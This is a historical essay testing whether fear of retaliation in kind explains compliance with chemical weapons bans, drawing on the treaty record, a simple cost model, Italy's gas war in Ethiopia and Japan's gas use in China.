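# Weapons Bans Broken Against Adversaries Who Could Not Retaliate in Kind

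## The claim that weapons bans rest on fear of retaliation

Since the late nineteenth century, governments have agreed by treaty to give up certain weapons in war, among them poison gas, germ weapons and expanding bullets. No world police force enforces these treaties, so students of war have long asked why states obey them. A common answer among both soldiers and scholars is the reciprocity account, which holds that states keep a weapons ban because they fear retaliation in kind, meaning a reply with the same class of weapon. Abraham Sofaer, then the legal adviser of the US State Department, argued in January 1987 that reciprocity had historically been "the major sanction underlying the laws of war". He objected to a new treaty because it would have forbidden the United States to reply in kind to attacks on its civilians.

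Japan's conduct between 1937 and 1945 seems to illustrate the claim well. Japanese forces used gas in China, whose army had little or none, and largely refrained from using it against American forces, whose government had its own stocks. Fear of American gas is the obvious candidate to explain the difference. A legal duty towards the Americans does not explain it, since the United States did not join the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the main ban on gas, until 10 April 1975, according to a list of parties that ProCon reproduces.

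Fear of retaliation is not the only possible explanation, because the Chinese and American armies differed in more than their stocks of gas, including their protective equipment and the strength of their foreign allies. A proper test of the reciprocity account needs more cases in which a state used a banned weapon against an enemy that could not retaliate in kind, as well as cases in which a strong state faced such an enemy and held back.

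### Bans written as bargains

The text of the early gas treaties gives the reciprocity account some support, because the drafters made the duty not to use gas conditional. In *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009), the legal scholar Sean Watts traces the existing law of war to rules that depended on reciprocity, which he divides into two components. Under obligational reciprocity, a rule applies only in conflicts between parties with parallel legal commitments. Observational reciprocity lets a party suspend or stop its own compliance when the other side commits a breach.

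The gas declaration signed at The Hague on 29 July 1899 is a clear example of reciprocal obligation. The text, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, commits the parties not to use projectiles whose sole object is to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The promise was binding only "in the case of a war between two or more of them". It lapsed as soon as a state outside the declaration joined one of the belligerents, even between parties that had promised restraint to each other. A people with no government among the parties had no claim under it.

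The Geneva Protocol kept much of this design. Delegates signed it on 17 June 1925, at the close of a League of Nations conference on the arms trade, and it came into force on 8 February 1928. It forbids the use in war of poisonous gases and bacteriological methods, but leaves states free to develop, make and store them. Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the Protocol works as a contract, because the parties "agree to be bound as between themselves". If one belligerent breaks it, another party to the conflict may answer with the same weapons. It places no restraint on a state fighting an enemy that has not joined, a colony without recognised sovereignty, or an insurgent group.

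Many governments made this explicit by joining the Geneva Protocol with a no-first-use reservation, which states that the Protocol binds them only towards other parties, and only until an enemy or an enemy's ally attacks with the banned weapons. The Soviet Union joined on these terms in 1928 and Britain in 1930. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research organisation, judges in its archived page *Geneva Protocol* that these reservations, together with the Protocol's contractual form, turned it into a no-first-use agreement. The page lists 23 states that still hold reservations, including China, India, Israel, Syria and the United States, although many others have withdrawn theirs.

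The reservation preserved a working threat only for states with a chemical industry. Other states had no means to exercise the right it gave them, and the negotiators knew it. A League committee had warned in 1924 that a hostile neighbour with a large chemical industry could secretly gain an immense superiority and strike an unprepared population. At the 1925 conference the American delegation first proposed to ban the export of war gases, and the smaller powers saw at once that this would leave the producing countries armed and everyone else unable to retaliate in kind. General de Marinis of Italy was among those who pressed the point, arguing that a ban on trade had little value without a ban on use. Ten years later Italy used gas in Ethiopia. As Zanders reads the debate, only disarmament could have removed the threat for everybody, and the conference had no mandate for that.

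The general law of war contained a second conditional device, the belligerent reprisal. This is an otherwise unlawful act of war, claimed as lawful because it answers the enemy's earlier breach. Unlike revenge, it is meant to make the enemy stop. Customary law requires the government to confirm the breach, try protests and other remedies first, take the decision at the highest level, keep the response proportionate and announce it publicly as a reprisal. The response need not use the same weapon, although an identical one is easiest to defend as proportionate.

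Abraham Lincoln's order of July 1863 is a clear example of using the threat of retaliation to enforce the laws of war. The Confederacy was killing and enslaving captured Black soldiers of the Union army. Lincoln ordered that a Confederate prisoner be executed for every Union soldier killed in violation of the laws of war, and that one be put to hard labour for every Union soldier enslaved. The threat had force because the Union held Confederate prisoners. A right of reprisal protects only those with something to withhold or inflict, and the Protocol's reservations had the same limit.

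### Duties that no longer depend on the enemy

After 1945 the law moved away from making a state's obligations depend on its enemy's conduct. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands, require states to respect the rules "in all circumstances" and outlaw reprisals against the people they protect. The treaties that banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 contain the phrase "never under any circumstances". Each party makes its promise individually, so it remains bound even if an enemy breaks the treaty or never joined it. Most states with reservations to the Geneva Protocol withdrew them to avoid contradicting the newer texts.

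Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, closed another gap, because the Protocol does not cover civil wars. Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, prepared for the ICRC in 2005, lists bans on poison, biological weapons and chemical weapons as customary rules that apply in both internal and international conflicts. According to the ICRC's casebook, reciprocity still matters for whether a treaty applies between two states, but a state to which it does apply must not stop respecting it because the other side has.

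Reprisals have not vanished entirely. The ICRC describes a trend towards outlawing them, and a 1977 protocol forbids reprisal attacks on civilians. Britain accepted that protocol in 1998 but reserved the right to retaliate for serious and deliberate attacks on its own civilians, after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level. Sofaer's 1987 complaint concerned the same protocol. The legal argument continues. *Are Belligerent Reprisals against Civilians Legal?* (Ford, 2021) describes Ford's published reply to Scott Sagan and Allen Weiner, who had discussed the question in *International Security*.

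States have written treaty duties that still bind them after an enemy's breach, which is odd if only fear of retaliation kept them in line. One reply is that what a treaty says and what states do are separate matters. In *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law*, the political scientist Bryan Peeler argues against what he calls the "humanization" thesis, the view that states now accept the laws of war as right in themselves, whatever their opponents do. He distinguishes legal reciprocity, the conditions that states write into treaties, from strategic reciprocity, which a state can practise as policy without a legal basis. He adds that states also kept some conditions in the treaties, as rules about which wars and which fighters the protections cover.

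Peeler's test concerns prisoners, but the same reasoning applies to weapons. He expects the United States to grant prisoner-of-war status to insurgents who break the rules if they can do it serious harm, above all by holding many captured Americans, and to refuse it if they cannot. In Vietnam, where both the North Vietnamese army and the Viet Cong held Americans, Washington treated Viet Cong detainees as prisoners of war. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it denied that status to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, who held few. The adversaries broke the rules in both wars, but American policy differed according to what each could do in return. Two wars fought by one country are limited evidence, and Peeler chose them as a hard case for his theory. James Morrow's statistics on interstate wars point in a similar direction. Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War* reports that Morrow found joint ratification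 increased both mutual restraint and the likelihood of reciprocal violation once restraint failed.

Peeler has since broadened the idea. His 2025 Lieber Institute essay, *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die*, gives three reasons why reciprocity persists: states comply partly because they expect benefits, the rules themselves embody an idea of fairness, and governments gain legitimacy from being seen to follow them. His *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (Lieber Institute, 2026) uses the scholar Robert Keohane's term "diffuse reciprocity" for restraint that a state expects the wider world to reward over time, even if the enemy never returns it.

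Many governments may well care about approval from allies and the public, but counting that approval as reciprocity makes the claim much harder to test. A state that spares a helpless enemy then fits the theory as well as one that gasses him. The narrow version, that states obey bans because they fear the same weapon in return, can be proved wrong, and it is the version that cases of asymmetric use challenge.

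### When restraint pays

The narrow version fits into one line of algebra, of a kind common in the study of repeated games (situations in which the same players meet again and again). Suppose a government can break a ban now for a one-time gain g, perhaps a town taken or a campaign shortened. Let p be the chance that the victim can retaliate. If it can, it does so in every later period, and each period of retaliation costs the attacker L. The attacker gives the future a weight δ between 0 and 1, so that a loss one period away counts at δ times its size, a loss two periods away at δ² times, and so on. The whole stream of losses adds up to δL/(1−δ). Let c stand for every other cost of breaking the ban. Restraint then pays when

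c + δpL/(1−δ) > g

As an invented example, suppose g = 2, L = 1, δ = 0.8 and, for now, c = 0. Then δ/(1−δ) is 4, so an attacker facing an enemy who is certain to retaliate (p = 1) expects to lose 4 and gain 2, and holds back. If the enemy has only a one-in-four chance of retaliating (p = 0.25), the expected loss falls to 1, and the ban fails. The threshold is p = 0.5.

Suppose that the attacker's losses from breaking the ban, apart from retaliation, come to c = 1.5. At p = 0.25 the left-hand side rises to 2.5, which exceeds 2, so the state keeps the ban again even though the enemy is no stronger. The tipping point drops to p = 0.125. If the victim has no chance of retaliating, the retaliation term disappears, and neither the attacker's patience nor the harm retaliation would do affects the result. The state then breaks the ban because g = 2 exceeds c = 1.5. A victim who cannot retaliate is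 safe only if c exceeds g.

An impatient government, such as one that expects to collapse next month, may break a ban even against a well-armed enemy. With δ = 0.5 and p = 1, the retaliation term is only 1, which is less than 2. Such a breach does not refute the reciprocity account. The value of g can also differ from one victim to the next. An army without gas often lacks good protection against it, which makes the weapon more useful, and with g = 5 the ban fails in this example even at p = 1. A gas attack on an unprotected enemy is therefore not enough to show whether the attacker acted because it had nothing to fear or because it had more to gain.

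### What else might hold a strong state back

The term c has so far covered everything except retaliation. It could include three kinds of cost, which lead to different expectations about weak victims.

The taboo account holds that a ban restrains leaders because they and their publics regard the weapon as illegitimate, whatever the enemy can do. The language of the 1920s often reflects this view. The Protocol's preamble appeals to "the general opinion of the civilized world", and when Poland asked the 1925 conference to add germ weapons, the American delegate Theodore Burton accepted, although his instructions did not mention them, because he thought such warfare "so revolting and so foul" that every civilised nation must condemn it. In 1920, however, the League's military advisers had judged gas cruel but no crueller than certain other weapons when used against combatants, and condemned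 only its use on civilians. So if a taboo on gas exists, it had to develop over time, and it may not have protected everyone equally, since the phrase "the civilized world" could be read to exclude some victims. If the taboo account is right, leaders should hold back from using a banned weapon against an enemy who cannot retaliate, even when it would help them, and their private papers should show that they rejected it as wrong and not merely as risky.

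Third-party costs are punishment or loss of support from states outside the fight, such as sanctions, an arms supplier halting deliveries, an ally drifting away or, in the extreme, a new enemy. If these costs restrain attackers, a weak victim's safety should depend on who cares about it and how much the attacker needs them. An isolated victim would have little protection, and an attacker whose patron tolerated its conduct would have little to fear. A careful attacker would probably also start on a small scale, deny everything and watch how other governments react. This account overlaps with the reciprocity account when an outside power threatens to use the banned weapon on the victim's behalf, because the attacker then risks retaliation in kind.

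Domestic opinion can penalise a leader for using a weapon, through lost votes, protest or failing morale, whether or not the leader personally objects to it. It did much to put gas on the diplomatic agenda. Zanders recounts that in 1920 France wanted the League's Council to go no further than existing law, but conceded that the Council had to express some opinion because the press knew the subject was up for discussion. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the expert subcommittee on gas concluded that no limit on its use against armed forces was practicable, but the American delegation, which had to answer to its public, overrode the subcommittee. A public that presses for a treaty in peacetime may want something else in a long war. If voters believe that the weapon would bring their own soldiers home sooner, domestic opinion reduces c or even makes it negative. On this account,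 restraint towards a weak enemy should vary with what citizens can find out, their power to punish the government and their feelings about the people attacked.

Under the reciprocity account, by contrast, a ban gives a weak victim no protection. When p is near zero and c is small, the account predicts that a state will break the ban whenever it expects a worthwhile gain from the weapon, and keep breaking it until the victim acquires the weapon or the gain runs out. If the state holds back, the account can explain its restraint only by assuming that the weapon was of no use.

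### Why restraint has to be counted too

A list of famous breaches does not establish the reciprocity account, even though many of the victims could not retaliate. Suppose, using invented figures, that strong states had 100 occasions on which a banned weapon would have helped them, 90 against enemies who could not retaliate and 10 against enemies who could. If the states broke the ban 9 times against the first group and once against the second, 90 per cent of the breaches would have been against enemies who could not retaliate. Yet the rate of breach would be 10 per cent in both groups, so the enemy's ability to retaliate would have made no difference. Testing whether fear of retaliation matters therefore also requires data on the occasions when a banned weapon would have helped a state but the state did not use it.

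Cases of restraint are harder to collect than violations. An attack leaves casualties and witnesses, while a decision not to attack may leave only a memorandum, or no record at all. A war in which a state did not use a banned weapon counts as restraint only if the state had the weapon, saw a real use for it and had little reason to fear retaliation. If a government did not use gas because the wind was wrong or the front was moving too fast, its decision is not evidence of the ban's force. Records of such decisions survive best for governments that later opened their archives, so the known cases of restraint come disproportionately from a few countries, above all the United States.

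Comparing how one government treated enemies who could retaliate with how it treated enemies who could not removes some of this difficulty. Japan's conduct in China and in the Pacific allows such a comparison. The leaders, the arsenal and the government's general attitude to treaties were roughly the same in both places, so they cannot explain a difference in conduct. But the weapon's usefulness differed, and so did the standing of the two enemies in the eyes of the government or the outside world. What leaders wrote and said while they were deciding is therefore as important as evidence as what their armies then did.

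## Italian gas in Ethiopia, 1935–36

Spain and Italy had already used gas in colonial wars of the 1920s against people who could not retaliate with it. Between 1924 and 1926 Spain dropped mustard gas, which blisters the skin, eyes and lungs, on the Riffians, who were fighting for independence in northern Morocco. The historian Mattioli's study of the Ethiopian war, *Entgrenzte Kriegsgewalt* (2003), describes Spanish attacks on villages and drinking water as well as on fighters. Italy used gas on a smaller scale in Libya, its North African colony, beginning with air attacks in January 1928. It ratified the Geneva Protocol on 3 April 1928, but in July 1930 the governor of Libya, Marshal Pietro Badoglio, had the air force drop gas on the oasis of Taizerbo, where rebels had taken shelter. The Protocol did not protect the rebels because they had no state that could join it.

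Ethiopia had belonged to the League of Nations since 1923, and it joined the Geneva Protocol about two weeks before Italy invaded on 3 October 1935. Mattioli dates its accession to 18 September. *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009) gives 20 September and adds that neither country appears to have made a reservation. Italy was therefore fully bound not to use gas against Ethiopia, which had no gas with which to retaliate.

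### From plan to use

Italian leaders had adopted gas as an option long before Ethiopian soldiers could have provoked its use. In a memorandum of 30 December 1934 to Badoglio, the chief of the general staff, Mussolini called for absolute superiority in artillery and gas. Carnevale (2023), in *Proteste inascoltate*, a study of the diplomatic archives, reports that the heads of the armed services confirmed at a meeting on 9 May 1935 that gas would be used, and that Italy then built up stocks in Eritrea and Somalia, its colonies on Ethiopia's borders. The day before that meeting, the Italian ambassador in Paris had formally complained that ships were delivering gas to the Ethiopians. Carnevale judges the story false, but Italian pressure did stop French arms from reaching Ethiopia. The Ethiopians ordered 3,000 gas masks from Japan, but the masks got only as far as the port of Djibouti, and arrived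 there after the war had ended.

Newspapers falsely reported Italian gas attacks in October 1935. Carnevale traces these reports partly to Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, who had suggested that the press report gas bombing as soon as war broke out, whether or not it had happened, so that pressure from other countries would deter Italy from using gas. The United Press agency carried such a story on 9 October and *The Times* followed six days later, but the reports did not deter Italy.

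Italy began using gas after Ethiopia's northern armies attacked in mid-December. About 40,000 men under Ras Immirù, a senior nobleman, drove an Italian division back 60 kilometres, and Badoglio, who had taken command in late November, considered withdrawing to the Eritrean border. On 22 December Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas on Immirù's men as they crossed the Takkaze river. Thirty years later Immirù told the historian Angelo Del Boca that several hundred men screamed as blisters covered their bare feet, hands and faces, that others took hours to die after drinking from the river, and that local farmers were among the victims. On 24 December General Rodolfo Graziani, who commanded the southern front, began using gas too. From then on the Italians used it in almost every operation.

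Historians disagree about how badly the Italians needed gas. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (1971) argued in *The Rise of CB Weapons* that the battle orders in Badoglio's memoirs show an army able to cope without chemical weapons. Carnevale thinks the front was never in danger of collapse. Mattioli takes the Ethiopian advance more seriously and stresses that Mussolini wanted it stopped before the Italian public grew uneasy.

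The gas was useful mainly because the victims were defenceless. Most Ethiopian soldiers fought barefoot or in sandals and had no masks or protective clothing. The masks the government hurriedly bought for the Imperial Guard gave little protection, since mustard gas also burns the skin. Civilians had no shelters and did not know what the liquid was. Italian commanders used gas to close off routes, break up troop concentrations and terrorise villages by poisoning their water and herds. Even so, Mattioli and SIPRI both conclude that Italy would have won without it, though SIPRI thinks it probably shortened the war. In the inequality above, the gain g was a quicker victory, which was large because the enemy had no protection, and the chance p of retaliation in kind was zero.

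### What the figures are worth

The most exact count, in a US military intelligence bulletin of July 1941, is 4,336 mustard bombs and 540 bombs filled with an irritant. Grip and Hart, who reproduce these numbers, note that the bulletin relied on information compiled by the British War Office, and that American intelligence regarded such material as "reasonably confirmed". Historians who later searched Italian military archives found records of at least 1,100 mustard bombs of the heaviest type on the two fronts up to April 1936, plus several hundred smaller ones. The historian Alberto Sbacchi puts the heavy bombs at about 1,600. Mattioli advises some caution with the archival numbers, which come from the files of the force that dropped the bombs. The American and Italian counts could both be right if most of the 4,336 bombs were small, but that total is not broken down by size.

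The casualty figures are much weaker. The best known, 15,000 gas casualties out of 50,000, comes from a 1962 Soviet handbook on chemical defence. Later writers took it from SIPRI, which repeats it without explaining how the Soviet writers arrived at it. The total of 50,000 is doubtful because in 1946 the Ethiopian government counted 275,000 military and civilian victims for the same seven months. Del Boca estimated that gas bombing had killed several thousand people by the end of April 1936, while Emperor Haile Selassie told the League that it had killed tens of thousands. Since casualties include the injured, 15,000 casualties and several thousand deaths could both be correct. The claim that gas caused 30 per cent of Ethiopian losses is little better than a guess. Grip and Hart doubt that anyone will ever establish reliable numbers.

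Nobody now seriously disputes that the Italians used gas on a large scale, repeatedly and on orders from the top, but historians have revised some details as the archives opened. Haile Selassie told the League that aircraft had sprayed whole districts with a "death-dealing rain", and both SIPRI and Grip and Hart accept that the Italians moved from bombs to spraying. Mattioli calls the spray aircraft a legend, and reports that Del Boca, who once believed the Ethiopian accounts, changed his mind. SIPRI also thought that only aircraft had delivered gas, but Italian records show that artillery fired irritant shells in February 1936.

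### Gas after the fall of Addis Ababa

Accounts differ by three years on when the attacks stopped. SIPRI places the last recorded incidents in the second week of April 1936, and Grip and Hart also give April. This date rests on reports from foreign doctors and ambulance crews, newspaper correspondents and Ethiopian communiqués. Most of these sources stopped reporting in May, when the emperor fled and Italian troops took the capital, Addis Ababa, so the end of their reports is weak evidence that the attacks ended.

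Mattioli finds from the air force's own records that Italian aircraft dropped heavy mustard bombs in every month until the end of November 1936, and that by the summer of 1939 they had used about 350 of them, along with 200 irritant bombs, against the Ethiopian resistance. Baudendistel (1998), in *Force versus law*, a study of the ICRC during the war, cites a breakdown that comes to some 100 tonnes of mustard bombs in this later period. He found no mention of this bombing in the ICRC documents he consulted. In 1939 Italian units used mustard gas against people hiding in a cave, among them women, children and the elderly. The case came to light in 2006 through documents that the researcher Matteo Dominioni found in a military archive. Il manifesto global, the English edition of an Italian newspaper, puts the dead at between 800 and 1,500.

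The later use matters for the reciprocity account because by then Italy had declared victory, no Ethiopian offensive threatened its army, and the government had time to consider what it was doing. It went on using gas against fighters who still could not retaliate in kind.

### Denial, reprisal and "civilisation"

Italy at first denied the gas attacks, and Mussolini's regime forbade Italian correspondents to report them. As foreign accounts multiplied, the government instead told the League that the Protocol did not prohibit gas as a reprisal for other illegal acts. It accused the Ethiopians of torturing and mutilating prisoners, killing non-combatants and firing dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body. Some of the accusations had a basis. Grip and Hart write that both armies committed atrocities, and a Belgian officer who had advised an Ethiopian commander gave a statement on the mutilation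 of Italian prisoners. On 24 December, the Ethiopian foreign minister, Heruy, rejected the charge about bullets and predicted that Italy would use it to cover its own breaches.

The Protocol did not excuse Italy's use of gas as a response to expanding bullets. Those bullets fall under a separate declaration of 1899, so even a no-first-use reservation would not have released Italy from its duty under the Protocol. Italy's only remaining defence was the general right of belligerent reprisal. Even if that right survived alongside the Protocol, Italy did not meet its conditions. It denied its gas attacks while they were under way instead of announcing them, and poisoning villages' water is hard to defend as a proportionate response to bullets fired by soldiers.

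The dates of Mussolini's telegrams are the strongest evidence against Italy's claim that it used gas in reprisal. Baudendistel lists the reasons Mussolini gave in them. On 27 October 1935 he allowed gas as a last resort "to overcome enemy resistance", and on 16 December "for supreme reasons of defence". He did not mention the enemy's methods of war until 28 December, six days after the attack on the Takkaze. By 9 January 1936 his stated reason was only "in case of necessity". Baudendistel calls the reprisal argument "a pure lie".

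The third argument was that Ethiopia was not a civilised nation. Filippo Cremonesi, the president of the Italian Red Cross, wrote to the ICRC in January 1936 of "barbaric, primitive warriors" who misused the red cross emblem. Mussolini told the Swiss ambassador that Italy would itself bring the Ethiopians hospitals, schools and "all the advantages of civilization". The argument had no legal basis, because the Protocol sets no test of civilisation for its members. Italy had also treated Ethiopia as an equal when it suited, and in 1928 had signed a treaty of friendship that promised at least twenty years of peace. The argument still had an audience, since an ICRC history of the hospital bombings finds the same colonial attitude elsewhere in the West and within the ICRC itself. Mattioli lists five conditions that made the gas attacks easier, including the invaders' racism and Ethiopia's inability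 to strike back with chemicals.

### Why outside powers imposed so little cost

Mussolini worried about foreign reactions enough to adjust the timing and targets of attacks, but not enough to give up gas. Italy's main advance ran across the central plateau, the region farthest from British and French colonies. He spared Addis Ababa from bombing because foreigners lived there. He dropped an early idea of using germ weapons because he expected more political harm than military benefit, and because they would have endangered Italian troops. Mattioli finds that the gas attacks paused for a few days whenever international protests grew especially loud, then resumed once the anger passed. Early in January 1936 Mussolini asked his commanders to avoid further incidents, while assuring Badoglio that he remained in favour of "hard war".

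He had judged the other governments correctly. The League condemned Italy as the aggressor on 7 October 1935, and its economic sanctions took effect on 18 November. They left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Mattioli thinks that an oil embargo and a closed canal would have created massive obstacles for Italy. Britain and France held back mainly because they wanted Italy as an ally against Hitler's Germany. As the largest colonial powers, they were also badly placed to condemn a colonial conquest on moral grounds. The League also had to decide by consensus.

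None of the sanctions punished the use of gas as such. Haile Selassie protested to the League by telegram on 30 December 1935, and on 3 January his government asked for an impartial inquiry. Carnevale's archival work shows that the great powers opposed an inquiry throughout. Britain and France had known about Italian gas tests in Eritrea before the war began. Ethiopia also asked for loans, for the embargo on Italy to be extended to oil, iron and steel, and for an end to the arms embargo on Ethiopia. The League put off these requests for months and never condemned the way Italy was fighting. On 30 June 1936 the emperor asked the governments assembled in Geneva what they were willing to do for his country. They lifted the sanctions on 4 July, and most of them later recognised the annexation.

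Italy officially acknowledged the gas attacks only in 1996, when the defence minister, Domenico Corcione, confirmed that its armed forces had used chemical weapons in Ethiopia. By then historians had been documenting the attacks for about thirty years.

### What the Red Cross knew

The ICRC was among the best-informed outsiders. Its delegates, Sydney Brown and Marcel Junod, reached Addis Ababa in November 1935. On 30 December Italian aircraft bombed a Swedish Red Cross hospital at Melka Dida, on the southern front, with explosives and mustard gas, killing 42 staff and patients. In signed leaflets, the Italian commander Graziani told the Ethiopians that they deserved this for killing a captured Italian pilot. He was publicly announcing a reprisal, but against a hospital, which the Geneva Convention protected. Junod visited the site within days. In March 1936 he was on the Korem plain when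 the Italians destroyed a Red Cross aircraft and dropped mustard gas all around it. Brown sent photographs of a bombed British hospital to Geneva, including some of patients with mustard burns.

The ICRC's leaders kept their concerns private. Its president, Max Huber, wrote a cautious letter to Mussolini in January 1936, and a delegation that travelled to Rome in March went home satisfied. The committee feared for its neutrality and did not want to anger the Italian government. Some of its staff also doubted the reports. Baudendistel found that Étienne Clouzot, the head of the secretariat, remained sceptical about the use of gas although he saw all the news from the field. Italy had decorated Clouzot one month into the war. At a meeting on 3 July 1936, a committee member asked how to reconcile the duty of silence with the duty to speak for the human conscience. The president replied that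 they had kept silent because they "did not know the truth".

The ICRC had appealed publicly against poison gas in 1918, and it condemned the use of gas in Yemen in 1967, so its rules did not require it to stay silent about Ethiopia. An early public statement would have made Italy's denials much harder to maintain. It might not have changed British or French policy, since both governments already had their own reports and chose not to act on them.

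### The same government against Britain

In June 1940 Italy went to war with Britain, which had its own gas and had reserved the right to retaliate. Italy had the means to use gas in North Africa. It had kept chemical stores at Tripoli and Benghazi during the Ethiopian war, and British troops later captured 96 drums of blister agent outside Benghazi. It probably had gas in East Africa as well. Mattioli reports that Italy sent 3,300 of its heaviest mustard bombs there, and even on Sbacchi's higher count it had dropped fewer than 2,000 of them by 1939. Still, SIPRI's list of gas incidents in the Second World War includes no Italian attack on British forces.

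The reciprocity account predicts this restraint against the British. Mussolini had approved gas against Ethiopia within the previous five years, and the obvious change was that the enemy could now retaliate in kind. Mattioli finds that Mussolini's inner circle and the high command regarded gas as a normal weapon, so a general moral objection to it cannot explain the restraint. A taboo only against gassing Europeans could explain it, and this one government's record does not rule that out.

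The rival explanation, that gas would have been much less useful against the British, is harder to dismiss. SIPRI itself concludes that mustard gas was effective in Ethiopia because the victims had neither protection nor anti-aircraft defences. The British had both. During the 1935 crisis, their colonies at Aden, Gibraltar and Malta had already asked London for gas masks, and Malta had built shelters. In terms of the inequality, g fell as p rose, and either change could have been enough to keep Italy within the ban.

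Fear of British gas is probably part of the reason Italy did not use gas in North Africa, but the evidence does not establish that it was the deciding one. For Ethiopia, historians have Mussolini's dated telegrams, which give reasons. For North Africa, they have a captured store of gas, which proves that Italy could have used it but not whether anyone proposed doing so. Papers recording why Italy held back would help to settle the question.

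## Japanese chemical and biological weapons in China, 1937–45

Some records survive that show why Japan's army used gas against one enemy and not another, which is not true for Italy. Few remain because the government ordered the army to destroy its records when it surrendered in August 1945. The surviving sources are a handful of orders, some documents that Allied troops captured or former soldiers kept, and American officers' interviews with Japanese generals in the spring of 1946. The generals knew they might stand trial, and they lied on several points.

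The historian Walter Grunden relies heavily on those interviews in "No Retaliation in Kind", his chapter of Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues (2017), *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare*. He counts more than 2,000 Japanese uses of chemical weapons between 1937 and 1945, nearly all in China and only a few against the Allies in the Pacific. He thinks fear of retaliation in kind was the main reason for the difference. The two wars also differed in other ways, which complicates that conclusion.

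### How permission widened

Japan had used gas before on people who could not retaliate in kind. In 1930 the garrison in Taiwan, then a Japanese colony, bombed rebels at Wushe with lethal agents without approval from Tokyo, according to *Ōkunoshima and Japan's Chemical Arsenal* (Doglia 2018), a history of the island factory that made the army's gas. When full-scale war with China began in July 1937, the army ministry forbade lethal gas because it feared repercussions abroad. Units began to use milder agents within weeks.

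Many Japanese field commanders disliked using gas. According to the historian Bob Tadashi Wakabayashi, in *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, they thought it demeaning and feared that their troops would come to depend on it. At first the army used gas mainly for trials, with a future war against the Soviet Union in mind. By the spring of 1938 Chinese resistance had become so stubborn that units used it routinely. The commanders' distaste, which lasted less than a year, is the closest the Japanese record comes to supporting the view that a taboo restrains the use of chemical weapons.

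The Japanese army named its gases by colour to keep them secret. "Red" caused violent sneezing and vomiting, while "yellow" covered the blister agents mustard gas and lewisite. Tokyo allowed the use of red long before yellow, and the generals still insisted in 1946 that red was not a poison gas.

On 11 April 1938 Prince Kan'in Kotohito, the chief of the army general staff, signed a directive authorising gas in Inner Mongolia, according to WW2DB's *11 Apr 1938*, a volunteer-run timeline. In May the army used red and tear gas in its campaign for the railway junction of Xuzhou. General Hata Shunroku, the commander in central China, then requested and received permission from Imperial General Headquarters to use the same agents in his advance on Wuhan.

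Lethal agents followed a year later. Directive 452 of 13 May 1939 ordered field units to "employ special material yellow" in occupied territory and to study its value in operations. Researchers know the text from microfilm because the Tokyo archive that should hold the original cannot find it. In a report discovered by the historian Seiya Matsuno, a gas battalion in the mountains of Shanxi province recorded that on three days in July 1939 it fired 231 red and 48 yellow shells at Chinese positions, and it rated the yellow shells "extremely effective". In The Japan Times (2019), Matsuno called this the first confirmed record of Japanese ground forces using a blister agent in China. The army in South China also received permission in July 1940.

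Witnesses and documents disagree about who approved the use of gas. In its *Intelligence Report on Japanese Chemical Warfare* (1946), the chemical staff of the American occupation army (Office of the Chief Chemical Officer, GHQ AFPAC) concluded that the chief of the army general staff had authorised gas in China on his own, probably without asking the emperor first. Later evidence points to the emperor's involvement. According to Herbert Bix's *Hirohito and the Making of Modern Japan* (2000), on 15 May 1939 the emperor sealed an order for field studies of chemical warfare along the Soviet border, and in July 1940 he approved Kan'in's request concerning South China. Japanese historians generally agree that directives like No. 452 were issued with his knowledge. The officers who left him out of their accounts in 1946 had an obvious reason to protect him.

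Most of those officers also said that using gas against the Western powers would have required the emperor's personal decision, because those powers could retaliate against the Japanese homeland. Even if the officers understated his role in China, the army evidently treated gas use there as an operational matter and its use against the West as a decision for the head of state.

Japanese authorities tried to conceal the chemical weapons they permitted the army to use. The army called its chemical units "smoke" units to allay suspicion, according to a report from China's wartime capital, Chongqing, in the American bulletin *Tactical and Technical Trends*. The army called the red agent "special smoke". Matsuno thinks the army chose the mountains of Shanxi for its first use of blister agent because outsiders were less likely to find out. At home, the military police watched the workers on Ōkunoshima,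 officials removed the island from maps, and boards covered the windows of trains that passed within sight of it.

By 1939 the Japanese army had reason to think it would face little penalty if its use of gas was exposed, so it had less need for secrecy. The League of Nations condemned Japanese gas attacks in May 1938 and called for an investigation in September, but did no more. Doglia suggests that the League's weak response to Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia may have encouraged Tokyo to move on to lethal agents.

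### Wuhan and Yichang

The Japanese first used gas on a large scale during their drive up the Yangtze towards Wuhan in the summer and autumn of 1938. After fighting at Matang in early July, a British doctor, H. Talbot, gathered evidence by examining 19 Chinese soldiers, some of them with an American assistant military attaché and a missionary present. He judged six very seriously ill and expected five of them to die. Four other men had died before he could see them. China sent his findings to the League of Nations in August, as the New Zealand newspaper *Northern Advocate* reported in *Japanese Use Poison Gas* (1938).

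American military intelligence later named mustard as the apparent agent at Matang. If so, Japanese troops used a blister agent ten months before the directive ordering its use. A canister the Chinese captured in September contained only the sneezing agent.

The extent of gas use at Wuhan is uncertain. An often repeated figure is 375 occasions between August and October 1938. Historydraft's *The Emperor authorized the use of Toxic gas in Wuhan invasion*, a web timeline, gives that number without a source and attributes each authorisation to the emperor. Hata first told his American interrogator that headquarters had approved every use, and then that his troops could use tear gas and sneezing gas "at any time" without specific permission. His second answer is more consistent with a large number of uses. There is no reliable count of gas casualties in the campaign.

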